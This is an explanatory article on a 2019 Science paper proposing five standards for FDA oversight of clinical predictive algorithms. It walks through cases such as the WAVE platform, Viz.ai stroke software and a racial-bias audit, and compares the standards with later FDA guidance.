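# "Regulation of predictive analytics in medicine" (Parikh, Obermeyer and Navathe, Science, 2019): five proposed standards for FDA oversight

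## What problem did the 2019 paper set out to solve?

In medicine, a predictive algorithm is software that estimates a patient's present condition or future risk from data such as vital signs, records or images. Hospitals use it to spot patients who are getting worse, or to move urgent scans up a radiologist's queue. In the United States, much of this software counts as a medical device, so its makers need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that also approves drugs, to sell it.

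In *Regulation of predictive analytics in medicine*, Parikh, Obermeyer and Navathe (2019) argued that the FDA was allowing predictive algorithms onto the market on too little evidence. The three-page article appeared in *Science* on 22 February 2019 with the subtitle "Algorithms must meet regulatory standards of clinical benefit". Broadly, a drug maker has to show that patients do better with the drug than without it, and the developer of a predictive biomarker (a measurement, such as a tumour mutation, that indicates which patients will respond to a treatment) has to show that the measurement is useful for that purpose. Parikh and colleagues wanted the same from the maker of an algorithm. Accurate predictions would not be enough without evidence that patients benefited from them. To that end, they proposed five standards, ranging from the design of the first studies to audits of products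 already in use.

Parikh was then a fellow in hematology and oncology at the University of Pennsylvania's medical school. Navathe was a professor of health policy and medicine at the same university and also worked at a Veterans Affairs medical center. Obermeyer was an acting professor of health policy and management at the University of California, Berkeley, according to *Man vs. Machine*, a Knowledge at Wharton interview with Parikh and Navathe about the article.

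The paper appeared when predictive analytics products had only just begun to arrive. Parikh told Axios that five years earlier AI and predictive analytics "had yet to make a meaningful impact in clinical practice", and called the pace of development since then "staggering" (*Scientists call for rules on evaluating predictive AI in medicine*, 2019).

### How the FDA handled medical software in 2019

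Under US law, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, and if it does not work chiefly through chemical action in the body, which would make it a drug. A device need not be a physical object, so software can qualify. For many years the FDA dealt mostly with software inside physical devices, such as the code that times a pacemaker's pulses or the software in drug infusion pumps and laboratory test kits. In 2013, it worked with its counterparts in other countries to define "software as a medical device" (SaMD) as software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device (Evans and Ossorio, 2018, *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software after 21st Century Cures*). An example is a program that reads retinal photographs on an ordinary computer.

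The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. According to an outline by UCLA Law, class I devices are low-risk and subject only to general rules about manufacturing and labeling, while class II devices are also subject to "special controls", which can include performance standards. Class III devices have the highest risk. How a maker can bring a device to market depends on its class and on whether a similar device is already on sale.

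Most devices that need FDA review go through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. Laboratory or software tests can be enough to show this, so a maker can get clearance without showing that patients fare better with the device, and the predicate's maker may not have shown it either.

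If a device has no predicate and its risk is low or moderate, its maker can request De Novo classification. The maker must then give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective in its own right, under the controls the FDA sets. For diagnostic software, this usually means a study of the software's accuracy. Once the FDA grants the request, makers of later devices can use the new device as a predicate and need only the 510(k) comparison. Class III devices require premarket approval, the most demanding route, for which makers normally run clinical trials.

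An FDA spokesperson told Axios that the agency had used its process for novel devices to authorize three recent algorithms: Viz.ai, which helps detect strokes in CT scans; IDx-DR, which detects the eye disease diabetic retinopathy; and OsteoDetect, which finds bone fractures. So not every early AI product was authorized as a copy of something older. But the usual evidence for such a product is an accuracy study, and Parikh and colleagues were asking for more than that. A program can find strokes on scans very reliably and leave patients no better off if the hospital was already finding them as fast as it could treat them.

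Some software escapes all of these routes. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, and section 3060(a) of that law removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, among them administrative programs, healthy-lifestyle apps and most electronic health records. It also removed part of what the field calls clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient. As Congress enacted it, the CDS exemption has four conditions:

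- The software does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a device that acquires signals.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

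The last condition matters most for the newer algorithms. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How FDA Regulates Artificial Intelligence in Medical Products* gives the example of a rules-based program that alerts a physician whenever a patient with high blood pressure should be prescribed medication. A physician can check that rule against a guideline in a minute, but nobody can do the same for a model that weighs thousands of variables at once. Under the statute's wording, then, opaque products mostly remain subject to FDA regulation, as Parikh and colleagues wanted. They disagreed with how much the agency required of those products, though in early 2019 it had not yet settled how it would interpret the four conditions.

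### Why newer algorithms fit the rules badly

Doctors had used prediction tools for decades without anyone calling for drug-style trials. Parikh and colleagues explain why this changed by comparing the older tools with newer ones. A traditional decision rule uses fewer than ten variables, which a clinician enters by hand. The Framingham score, for example, estimates a person's risk of heart disease from age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and a few other facts. The doctor sees every input, can catch a mistyped number, and knows roughly why a score is high.

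Newer algorithms can draw on thousands of variables, pull them automatically from the patient's record, and produce results that change with context. Each of these differences removes a check that was largely built into older rules. With thousands of inputs, the reasoning can look opaque even to experts, a point also made in *Rise of the Machines in Cancer and Other Areas of Health Care*, the Penn Center for Cancer Care Innovation's summary of the authors' ideas. When the tool runs automatically, no clinician decides whether it suits a particular patient at the time, and a flaw can affect patients across a whole hospital before anyone notices. If performance depends on context, good results from one hospital are weak evidence about another with different patients, equipment and record-keeping habits.

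The FDA's review pathways developed around products that stay the same. A reviewer assesses a device once, before sale, and a hip implant that was sound then will be built the same way next year. A single review is weaker evidence that an algorithm will keep working. The AI products that the FDA had authorized by 2019 were "locked", meaning that they did not keep learning from new data after release. But a locked model can still lose accuracy when patients and medical practice change, and this was a more immediate worry than software changing itself.

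Parikh, Obermeyer and Navathe believed that the barrier to entry for advanced algorithms "has been low", and recent clearances made them doubt how rigorous the process was. They saw tougher standards as more than an obstacle. The Penn summary suggests that lax regulation may be part of the reason the technology hasn't fulfilled its potential, because regulators who don't demand the most useful tools are less likely to get them. Deixler, Richards and colleagues (2023) describe the opposite concern, that the traditional device framework could slow these products' entry to the market and limit what they achieve. Both effects could be real at once, and which is larger depends on how many of the products help patients. Hardly anyone had measured that in 2019.

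### The WAVE Clinical Platform

"Regulation of predictive analytics in medicine" uses the WAVE Clinical Platform, made by Excel Medical of Jupiter, Florida, as its main cautionary case. The paper describes WAVE as the first predictive surveillance platform that the FDA cleared. WAVE collects data from hospital patients' monitors and shows it to staff on phones, tablets and desktops. Its predictive part is an index that considers several vital signs together. The company told Gizmodo that a slight fall in breathing rate might not set off an ordinary monitor, but the same fall alongside a spike in blood pressure would be an early sign of trouble. Each patient gets a score from one to five, and staff receive an alert at three or above.

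"First" applies only to the combination of index and delivery platform, which was new in 2018. Excel Medical itself called that combination the first of its kind, as reported by Black (2018) in *Predictive Patient Surveillance System Receives FDA Clearance*. The index, Visensia, is older and came from OBS Medical, a spin-out of Oxford University. According to reframe[Tech], a German project on algorithms and the public good, it received European marketing approval in 2010 and FDA clearance in 2011, and Excel Medical later licensed it.

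The researchers tested the index clinically at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, on a step-down unit (a ward for patients who need closer watching than an ordinary ward provides, but not intensive care). At first the index ran in the background while nurses gave standard care; later the nurses could see it and respond to its alerts. The researchers mainly measured vital-sign instability, meaning how often and for how long a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure or blood oxygen went past set limits. This is a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as survival. It is also rather close to the data the index is built from, so an improvement in it is weaker evidence of benefit than it might seem.

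Excel Medical's publicity used a more striking figure, which Black relays: six unexpected deaths in the control cohort and none in the trial cohort. If the index caused that difference, it would be the sort of benefit Parikh and colleagues were asking for. But six deaths is a small number, and the two cohorts were on the unit at different times, without random assignment. Staffing, the mix of patients or chance could account for much of the difference.

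The FDA cleared WAVE on 4 January 2018 through the 510(k) route, as a cardiac monitor. Black reports that the Pittsburgh studies factored into the decision, and reframe[Tech] gives a similar account, but in the summary that accompanies the clearance letter, Excel Medical wrote that clinical evidence "was not necessary to show substantial equivalence". The predicate was Vital Sync, a pair of Covidien programs that route, store and display data from patient monitors. Excel Medical described WAVE as doing the same job, with three differences: WAVE is one product where Vital Sync is two, it accepts data from other manufacturers' sensors and from patients elsewhere in the hospital, and it keeps more data online. The tests Excel Medical reported covered software and compatibility. The eight-page document doesn't mention prediction or deterioration; the closest references are a few to "smart alarms"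 and one to "clinical analytics data sources".

Perhaps the Pittsburgh studies supported the index, which already had its own clearance from 2011, and the 2018 decision covered only the platform that carries it. This is a guess, because the summary does not mention Visensia by name. If it is right, WAVE is a poor example of the FDA accepting a weak endpoint for a predictive algorithm, because the agency was not asking for a clinical endpoint in 2018. It weakens the paper's broader complaint less, because a company could get a product cleared as software that moves and displays data and, five days later, announce it as a system to prevent unexpected deaths in hospital. The route has not changed since. In January 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared version 2.0 of WAVE, again by 510(k) and again as a cardiac monitor.

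### The biomarker precedent and the precertification pilot

Parikh and colleagues point to biomarkers to show that regulators could do better. In the early 2000s, researchers were finding thousands of candidate biomarkers, many through new ways of measuring genes and proteins, and it was hard to tell which would prove reliable. The field responded with standards for validating them, and the FDA later set up what became its Biomarker Qualification Program. A developer submits evidence that a biomarker is reliable for a stated use, and once the agency agrees, any drug company can rely on it for that use. AgencyIQ's *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform* dates the process to 2007 and notes that Congress wrote a three-stage version of it into law in 2016. That law, the 21st Century Cures Act, also removed some decision support software from device regulation.

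The parallel is fair because a biomarker and an algorithm's output are both numbers that doctors use to learn something about a patient. Both are worthless or harmful if they fail outside the group in which they were discovered. The FDA's Biomarker Qualification Program is a more mixed argument for regulation. AgencyIQ's title calls it sluggish, and *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program*, a 2026 white paper from Friends of Cancer Research, asks for a clearer, more predictable pathway in which confidence can build in tiers as evidence matures. Drugs are also not quite as strong a standard as the comparison implies. The FDA keeps a list of surrogate endpoints that have supported drug approvals, and trials of diabetes drugs use blood sugar in this way. But somebody has usually had to make the case that the surrogate tracks what matters to patients, and nobody had made that case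 for most algorithms in 2019.

Meanwhile, the FDA was moving in a different direction with a precertification program for digital health software, which it had begun in July 2017. It formally launched the pilot in January 2019, a month before the article. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Exploring New Approach To Software Oversight* (2019). The Presidential Innovation Fellows, a federal program that brings technologists into government, described the approach as looking first at the developer and only then at the product. Software makers can fix faults quickly, so the FDA wanted a process that could respond as fast while holding products to the same standard of safety and effectiveness.

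The draft model had four parts. The FDA would appraise a company's record of building good software. It would then decide what kind of review, if any, each of the company's products needed, and carry out a streamlined version of that review before sale. Afterwards, the company would collect data on how the product performed in real use. The Niskanen Center (2018), a Washington think tank, sent the FDA detailed comments on all four parts.

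Parikh and colleagues hoped that their standards would complement and strengthen this program. Even an excellent company can build an algorithm that predicts well and helps nobody, which a standard for the product might reveal but an appraisal of the company won't. The standards and the program fit together most naturally in the last part of the model, which used data from real use, because the same data is needed to check whether an algorithm still works a year after its release. But that part was among the least settled. In October 2019 three US senators, including Elizabeth Warren, wrote to the FDA about the program for the second time. MobiHealthNews reported that they questioned how well it would protect patients and whether the agency had the legal authority to run it, and asked exactly how the FDA planned to use the real-world evidence it collected.

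## What would each of the five standards require?

Four of the five standards concern the evidence a maker brings to the FDA before sale: what its studies measured, what they compared the algorithm with, what data the algorithm uses, and what clinicians are supposed to do with the output. The fifth covers checks after release. Navathe did not want the standards to apply to early development, where he thought trial-type standards would "stifle innovation". He told Knowledge at Wharton that they should apply later, and that regulators did not need to invent new ones for algorithms.

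### Meaningful endpoints

Parikh and colleagues wanted the FDA to judge an algorithm by an endpoint that matters in its own right, which could be a downstream outcome, such as overall survival, or a measure with clear clinical relevance, such as the number of misdiagnoses. The Penn Center for Cancer Care Innovation adds length of hospital stay. Makers would also have to examine how the algorithm affects groups at risk of bias, because it can produce good results on average and still harm a minority of patients.

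An accurate prediction helps a patient only if someone notices it, believes it and has a treatment to offer, all early enough to make a difference. The paper's example of an inadequate endpoint is vital-sign instability, which was used to test WAVE but doesn't show whether patients benefited.

This standard is looser than the comparison with drugs suggests. A count of misdiagnoses is much closer to a measure of accuracy than to a measure of survival, and it can improve without any benefit to patients. For example, a program that detects more tiny, harmless tumors will miss fewer cancers but send more people for unnecessary surgery. Accepting such measures was probably the practical choice, since survival trials are large and slow. Makers have rarely tested patient outcomes anyway, judging by the title of a 2026 article, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

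### Appropriate benchmarks

A benchmark is what a study compares the algorithm with. Parikh and colleagues complained that products were "almost never evaluated against a standard of care", meaning what clinicians already do without the product. This comparison matters because an algorithm that detects 90% of cases would still miss more than doctors who already detect 92%.

According to Axios's summary, the paper's good example was Viz.ai's stroke software, which the FDA authorized after it detected strokes on CT scans faster than neuroradiologists did. The software looks for a blockage in a large brain artery and alerts a specialist directly. Speed is a sensible measure because brain tissue keeps dying while the artery is blocked. Chatterjee (2019), in an abstract that Viz.ai reproduces on its website, reported a mean processing time of 5 minutes and a maximum of 8. At the same institution,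 notification under standard care took 32 minutes on average and 116 at most. The software could not process 41 cases, for reasons such as patient movement or inadequate contrast, so those patients would still have depended on standard notification.

That is a comparison with usual care, which most products lacked, but it tests software against clinicians, and the standard as its authors explain it requires something else. The Penn summary lists the relevant comparisons as a physician alone, an algorithm alone, and a physician with the algorithm's help. Parikh told Knowledge at Wharton that trials should build the tool into clinicians' existing work and show what improves, "rather than comparing the algorithm versus the clinician".

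That evidence was slow to arrive for stroke software. A later assessment for NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments and tests to use, found no study that evaluated the software in the way the assessment required. For Viz.ai's product used alone, the assessors estimated a sensitivity of 91.2% (the share of real blockages it detects) and a specificity of 85.0% (the share of patients without a blockage whom it correctly identifies as not having one). The specificity estimate was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 64.0% to 94.8%. The assessors had to rely on expert opinion to estimate how accurate the software would be alongside a human reader. So the product the paper holds up as an example meets the requirement for a benchmark, but the evidence left open whether doctors do better with the software than without it.

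Benchmarks also matter because an algorithm may predict only what clinicians already suspect. Navathe gave the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Algorithms learn from medical records, which mostly contain what clinicians decided to order, measure or write down. When an emergency doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and antibiotics, the algorithm flags possible sepsis because patients with those orders often turn out to have it. This gives the doctor no new information, since they ordered the tests because they suspected sepsis.

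The prediction in that story is correct, and an accuracy study would count it as a success. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* examined how common the problem is by training models on what was known at admission plus the charges from the first day in hospital. Charges mostly record what clinicians chose to do, and contain little direct information about how the patient's body was responding. The models still reached an AUC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a prolonged stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. (The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not; 0.5 is no better than chance.) Those results were close to published figures for models with the full electronic record. A high AUC is therefore poor evidence that an algorithm has detected anything its users have not, although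 the results don't prove that the fuller models merely copy doctors, since both kinds of data could carry much the same information about how ill a patient is.

### Interoperable and generalizable inputs

This standard would require makers to specify each input so that it means the same thing at every institution, and to train their algorithms on populations as broadly representative as possible.

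The first depends partly on how hospitals record data. If one hospital's record stores the time a nurse took a blood pressure and another's stores the time the nurse typed it in, a model that depends on how fast blood pressure is falling will produce different results for identical patients. A clinician entering the numbers by hand would probably have noticed the discrepancy.

Representative training data address a different failure, in which the inputs are correct but the patients differ from those the model was trained on. Stanford describes a test by James Zou and colleagues of a deep learning model, trained on Stanford's own patients, that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model was almost 10 percent less accurate on data from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland and from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In Boston, it was also more accurate for white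 patients than for others. Agreed definitions alone would not have prevented this, because X-rays are already about as standardized as medical data get.

Of the five standards, this may be the easiest to check, because it requires only records from elsewhere, not a trial. Obermeyer has since emphasized it most. In written testimony to the House oversight committee, Obermeyer (2025) urged the FDA to refocus its evaluation on how well an algorithm predicts in representative data that are new to it. That would be quicker than the agency's present process, which he called lengthy and opaque. It is also in tension with the endpoint standard he co-wrote in 2019, under which good predictions are not enough.

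### A specified intervention

A prediction helps only if it changes what someone does, so Parikh and colleagues wanted regulators to consider which interventions an algorithm's output should lead to, much as a drug's approval covers a dose and a group of patients. The Penn summary gives the example that predicting a surgical complication is of little use if the prediction cannot change the patient's care.

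Parikh's own research provides an example. When the article came out, he was already working on an algorithm that predicts short-term mortality in patients with cancer. He told Knowledge at Wharton that it was extremely accurate, but that it was sometimes hard to tell which variables mattered most. A mortality prediction alone does not give an oncologist a specific action to take, so the group linked it to a "serious illness conversation", in which a clinician asks a patient about their goals and wishes while there is still time to act on them.

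Manz, Parikh and colleagues reported the resulting randomized trial in *JAMA Oncology* in 2020. It ran for 20 weeks at nine oncology clinics in Pennsylvania, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. In this stepped-wedge trial, every clinic began with usual practice and switched to the new program at a randomly assigned time, so each supplied data both with and without it. Under the program, clinicians received a weekly email comparing their conversation count with their colleagues', and a list of up to six patients due the following week whose predicted risk of dying within 180 days was at least 10%. On the day of the appointment, a text message reminded them to consider the conversation.

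Clinicians held conversations at 1.3% of patient encounters under usual practice and at 4.6% under the program. Among high-risk patients, the rate rose about fourfold, from 3.6% to 15.2%, which still left roughly 85% of encounters without a conversation.

The choice of action also determined how good the algorithm had to be. A patient with a 10% predicted risk will most likely be alive in six months, so stopping that patient's chemotherapy because of the score would be indefensible. Asking about the patient's wishes does little harm if the prediction is wrong. Because the same algorithm could be acceptable for one purpose and dangerous for another, the FDA has good reason to review the algorithm and the action together.

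Although the trial was randomized, it has a weakness that the benchmark standard would expose. Clinicians got the predictions, the comparison with colleagues and the text messages as one package, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from the algorithm. Reminders based on a simple rule, such as cancer stage, might have done nearly as well. A conversation is also a surrogate endpoint, and a longer follow-up published in 2023 found that only one of the downstream outcomes examined had changed. The share of patients receiving chemotherapy or similar drugs shortly before death was 7.5% under the program, compared with 10.4% without it. The researchers found no effect on hospice enrollment, deaths in hospital or intensive care at the end of life.

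### Audits after clearance

Under the last standard, the FDA would require regular, rigorous postmarket audits. These would check for performance drift, the change in accuracy over time that affects even locked models, and for bias against particular groups, which may become visible only once an algorithm is used across a large population. Liu, Glocker and colleagues, in *The medical algorithmic audit*, add that AI systems tend to pick up accidental patterns in their training data and can't readily explain their outputs. The resulting errors are hard to predict, and people can miss them.

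Parikh and colleagues looked to Sentinel, the FDA's monitoring system for drugs, as an example to follow. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2023), Congress required the agency in 2007 to build a system to monitor drugs and biologics (medicines made from living material) for risks after they go on sale, using data from many sources covering 100 million patients. Sentinel's advantage is that the FDA can look for safety problems itself, without waiting for a doctor or a company to report them.

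The analogy has a practical gap because Sentinel has relied heavily on insurance claims. A claim shows which drug a pharmacy dispensed, but it does not normally show whether an alert appeared, what score the patient had, or whether the nurse dismissed the alert. Hospitals hold that information, if anyone does. Navathe acknowledged that some of the data might get back to the FDA but "a lot of it may not", and said that health systems would have to be key partners.

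In October 2019, eight months after the policy forum, Obermeyer and three other colleagues published an audit in *Science* that showed what such a check could find. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for programs of extra help, such as more attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital with the same patients' health records and costs.

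Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to be automatically selected for the program. At the cutoff score for selection, which marked the top 3% of patients, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers estimated that giving equally sick patients equal priority would have raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

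The algorithm was biased because its developers had trained it to predict how much a patient would cost, as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. It did not use race as an input, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, in part because they had poorer access to care. An accurate forecast of spending therefore ranked them as less needy. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that also predicted health, the bias fell by 84%.

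The algorithm would have passed an audit that checked only whether it still did its original job, because it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The manufacturer made roughly this defense, according to Omar in *Unabashed Bias*, citing the algorithm's accuracy for its original purpose and calling on hospitals to make sure that underserved patients got effective care. Obermeyer's team found the problem by checking the scores against illness, which is the endpoint standard applied after release. By 2021 he was also presenting solutions, as in the talk covered by Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms and What Can Be Done About It?* (2021).

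The case supports auditing more clearly than it supports auditing by the FDA, because the agency probably would not have reviewed a tool that ranks patients by expected cost to allocate places in a program.

### A sepsis alert, worked through

Navathe's sepsis example can show how the standards fit together. All the numbers here are invented.

A hospital admits 10,000 patients, of whom 500 have sepsis. Its sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it fires correctly for 400 patients and wrongly for 950 of the 9,500 who do not have sepsis. An accuracy study reports only these figures, which look respectable.

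If doctors had already suspected sepsis in 300 of the 400 patients, the alert told them something new about only 100. The accuracy study cannot show this because it lacks a comparison with doctors working without the alert, which the benchmark standard requires.

The outcome for those 100 patients depends on how the staff respond. If the alert comes with a clear instruction, and earlier treatment lowers the patients' risk of death by 5 percentage points, it averts 5 deaths. An alert that has no instruction and that nurses have learned to dismiss may avert none. The intervention standard covers the staff's response, and the endpoint standard requires the maker to count the deaths. In the first case, the hospital averts one death for every 270 alerts. That may well be worthwhile, but a full evaluation also includes the effects on the 950 patients with false alerts, some of whom will have received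 unnecessary antibiotics.

Showing that the alert reduces deaths would require a very large trial. If 15% of sepsis patients normally die, the alert reduces deaths among the 500 from 75 to 70, or from 15% to 14%. A conventional trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need roughly 19,000 sepsis patients in each arm, and so nearly 400,000 admissions per arm. This probably helps explain why companies measure vital signs and why Parikh and colleagues allowed endpoints short of survival.

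Then a second hospital buys the alert. It has the same number of patients and sepsis cases, but its doctors order blood cultures later. The algorithm depends on those orders, so its sensitivity falls to 60%.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 400 | 300 |
| False alerts | 950 | 950 |
| True alerts that are news to the doctor | 100 | 75 |
| Deaths averted | 5 | 3.75 |
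| Alerts per death averted | 270 | 333 |

The second column again assumes that doctors had already suspected three-quarters of the true cases. Testing at hospitals with different habits, under the standard on inputs, could have exposed the fall before sale. Agreed definitions would not have exposed it, because both hospitals record a blood culture in the same way but differ in how worried a doctor has to be before ordering one.

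After a model is sold, this job falls to an audit. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* would give much of it to a governance committee, which would monitor the kinds of patients on whom a model is used and flag those for whom it performs worse. For this alert, the committee would also need to know whether doctors already suspected sepsis when they saw the patients. If the 100 lost alerts all concerned patients whom nobody yet suspected of having sepsis, the alert averts no deaths and still interrupts staff 1,250 times. If they all concerned patients whose doctors were already treating them for sepsis, the alert still averts 5 deaths, or one per 250 alerts, which is slightly better than at the first hospital. Sensitivity would be 60% in both cases, so an audit of sensitivity alone could not distinguish them.

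## How do later FDA rules compare with the five standards?

Since 2019 the FDA has adopted parts of the five standards, mostly as advice. It has done the most on representative data and planning for updates, and the least on evidence that patients benefit, which was the paper's main recommendation.

Makers are legally required to follow only some of these documents. Statutes and regulations are binding, including the special controls that the FDA writes for particular types of device. On 30 November 2026, for example, the agency published special controls for software that analyzes images from swallowed capsule cameras, covering risks such as algorithm failure and false positives, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). Final guidance describes what the FDA currently thinks makers should do, and "should" means only a recommendation, according to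 the agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). Draft guidance is a proposal for comment, and discussion papers don't commit the FDA to anything.

| Standard | Binding law | Final guidance | Drafts and other documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful endpoints | No general rule that makers measure patient outcomes | Preset performance targets for planned updates, usually for accuracy | 2025 draft recommends reporting performance by patient group |
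| Appropriate benchmarks | 510(k) comparison with an earlier device, not with usual care | Comparison of an updated device with its original version | 2021 principles favor testing clinicians and software together |
| Interoperable and generalizable inputs | No general rule; special controls for some device types | Recommends representative data and testing at new sites | 2025 draft covers data in more detail |
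| A specified intervention | Label must give the intended use, not the action that should follow | Left out | Left out |
| Audits after clearance | Makers report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions; no routine audits | Recommends monitoring for makers with a change control plan | 2025 draft recommends monitoring plans; 2025 request for comment asks how to measure performance |

### Evidence before sale

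The FDA already had guidance on clinical evidence for SaMD when the *Science* article appeared. In December 2017 it had adopted a text, written with regulators from other countries, that gave makers three things to show:

- **Clinical association:** the output is related to the condition in question.
- **Analytical validation:** the software turns its inputs into that output correctly and reliably.
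- **Clinical validation:** the output serves its purpose in the patients and setting for which the maker intends it.

The 2017 guidance let a maker meet the last of its three conditions with evidence on patient outcomes, but it also accepted sensitivity and specificity. The hypothetical sepsis alert could have met all three conditions without anyone asking how many cases doctors had already suspected. The guidance therefore required much less than the first two standards.

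The FDA withdrew its baseline guidance on clinical evaluation of software as a medical device (SaMD) on 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). In *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD* (2026), McCarty wrote that the withdrawal seemed to fit a recent relaxation of digital health regulation. Manufacturers can still follow the international text, but the FDA no longer offers it as its own advice.

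The closest successor to the five standards is the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It covers a product's whole life, from design to use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). Among other things, the FDA would have makers describe their data, report performance in patient subgroups and plan how to monitor the device after sale.

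The FDA has been slow to finalize the draft. For fiscal 2026, the agency put it on its B-list of guidances to finish only if resources allowed (FDA, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*). It was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalizing it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The FDA sometimes uses patient outcomes as **endpoints**. In one hypothetical example from its 2024 guidance, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a particular disorder, then checks the new recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events. In another example, about patient monitoring, the only targets are sensitivity and false alarms. The choice of endpoint seems to depend on the device and its reviewers, with no general preference for outcomes.

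The FDA has come closer to the paper's standard on **benchmarks**, but only through guiding principles. In October 2021, it published ten of them for machine learning in medical devices with its Canadian and British counterparts. One is to prefer evaluating the clinician and the software as a team over evaluating the model alone, as the paper had proposed. However, the principles don't call for a comparison group of clinicians working without the software, so a study of the team can follow this principle without showing that the software improved anything.

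The FDA's later rules match the standard for **inputs** more closely. The FDA recommends that training and test data represent the intended patients in characteristics such as race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age. It also recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data. A maker who followed this advice would probably have noticed that Stanford's X-ray model did worse in Maryland and Boston. The rest of the standard calls for inputs that mean the same thing at every hospital, which depends more on how hospitals keep records than on anything the FDA has written.

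The FDA has largely left out the **specified intervention**. In its monitoring example, an alarm signals "that prompt clinical action is needed", and the staff decide which action. This is probably partly because Congress has told the FDA not to interfere in how doctors use approved devices on their patients. But that does not fully explain the omission, because an algorithm's label could recommend a response without forcing doctors to follow it, just as a drug label gives a dose without forcing them to prescribe it.

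### How a change control plan works

The FDA has focused mostly on how to let makers improve an algorithm after clearance, a problem the five standards barely address. Normally, a maker needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can easily have such an effect, so makers have a reason not to update a model even when they know how to improve it.

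In April 2019, less than two months after the *Science* article, the FDA published a discussion paper proposing the predetermined change control plan, in which a device's maker describes future updates in advance and the FDA reviews them along with the device. In its action plan of January 2021, the agency promised to develop the idea and to work on bias and on monitoring devices in use. Congress wrote the plans into law in December 2022, as section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. Makers can use the plans in all three routes to market, including 510(k) (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

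A plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. The second is a protocol that sets out what data the maker will use, how it will retrain and test the model, what results the new version must achieve, and how users will learn of the change. The third assesses the benefits and risks. If a later update is on the list and passes the tests in the protocol, the maker can release it without returning to the FDA.

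The FDA's monitoring example is an imaginary intensive-care device that reads heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects the start of physiologic instability. Under the device's plan, the maker may retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. The FDA gives no figures, but if the original sensitivity were 90% and the margin were 2 percentage points, the maker could release the update only after showing statistically that the new version's sensitivity is not below 88%, and showing that false alarms have fallen.

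Each update is always compared with the original device, not the most recent version. Otherwise, sensitivity could fall by 2 points with each update, dropping from 90% to 80% after five updates even though each one had passed.

In the second scenario, the maker retrains the model and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this but must file a new submission first, because the plan covers only detection and has no method for testing predictions. A similar distinction between monitoring and prediction arose with WAVE. The new submission need not include evidence that patients benefit, however, because a 510(k) might be enough.

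Change control plans are voluntary, but a maker who has one must follow its protocol when releasing a listed change. Otherwise the device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded", and selling such a device is illegal. The FDA doesn't treat it as a violation if the maker never makes the planned changes, so a model can lose accuracy for years while its plan goes unused. The plan permits updates, but it doesn't create a duty to check the model, as the fifth standard would have.

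### Should regulators lock an algorithm?

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (*Science*, December 2019), Babic, Gerke and colleagues asked whether a regulator should authorize only the version of an algorithm it has reviewed, or also let the algorithm learn and adapt after release.

If the regulator locks the algorithm, patients lose the improvements that new data could bring, and its performance can still drift. An algorithm that can adapt, however, may soon differ from the version that the regulator found safe.

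Babic and colleagues argued that regulators should focus less on specifying future changes in advance and more on continuous monitoring. They wanted regulators to check whether an algorithm remains reliable on new data and whether it treats similar patients similarly. The second test differs from Parikh and colleagues' check for group bias, because an algorithm could be equally accurate for Black and White patients and still give very different scores to two patients with nearly identical records.

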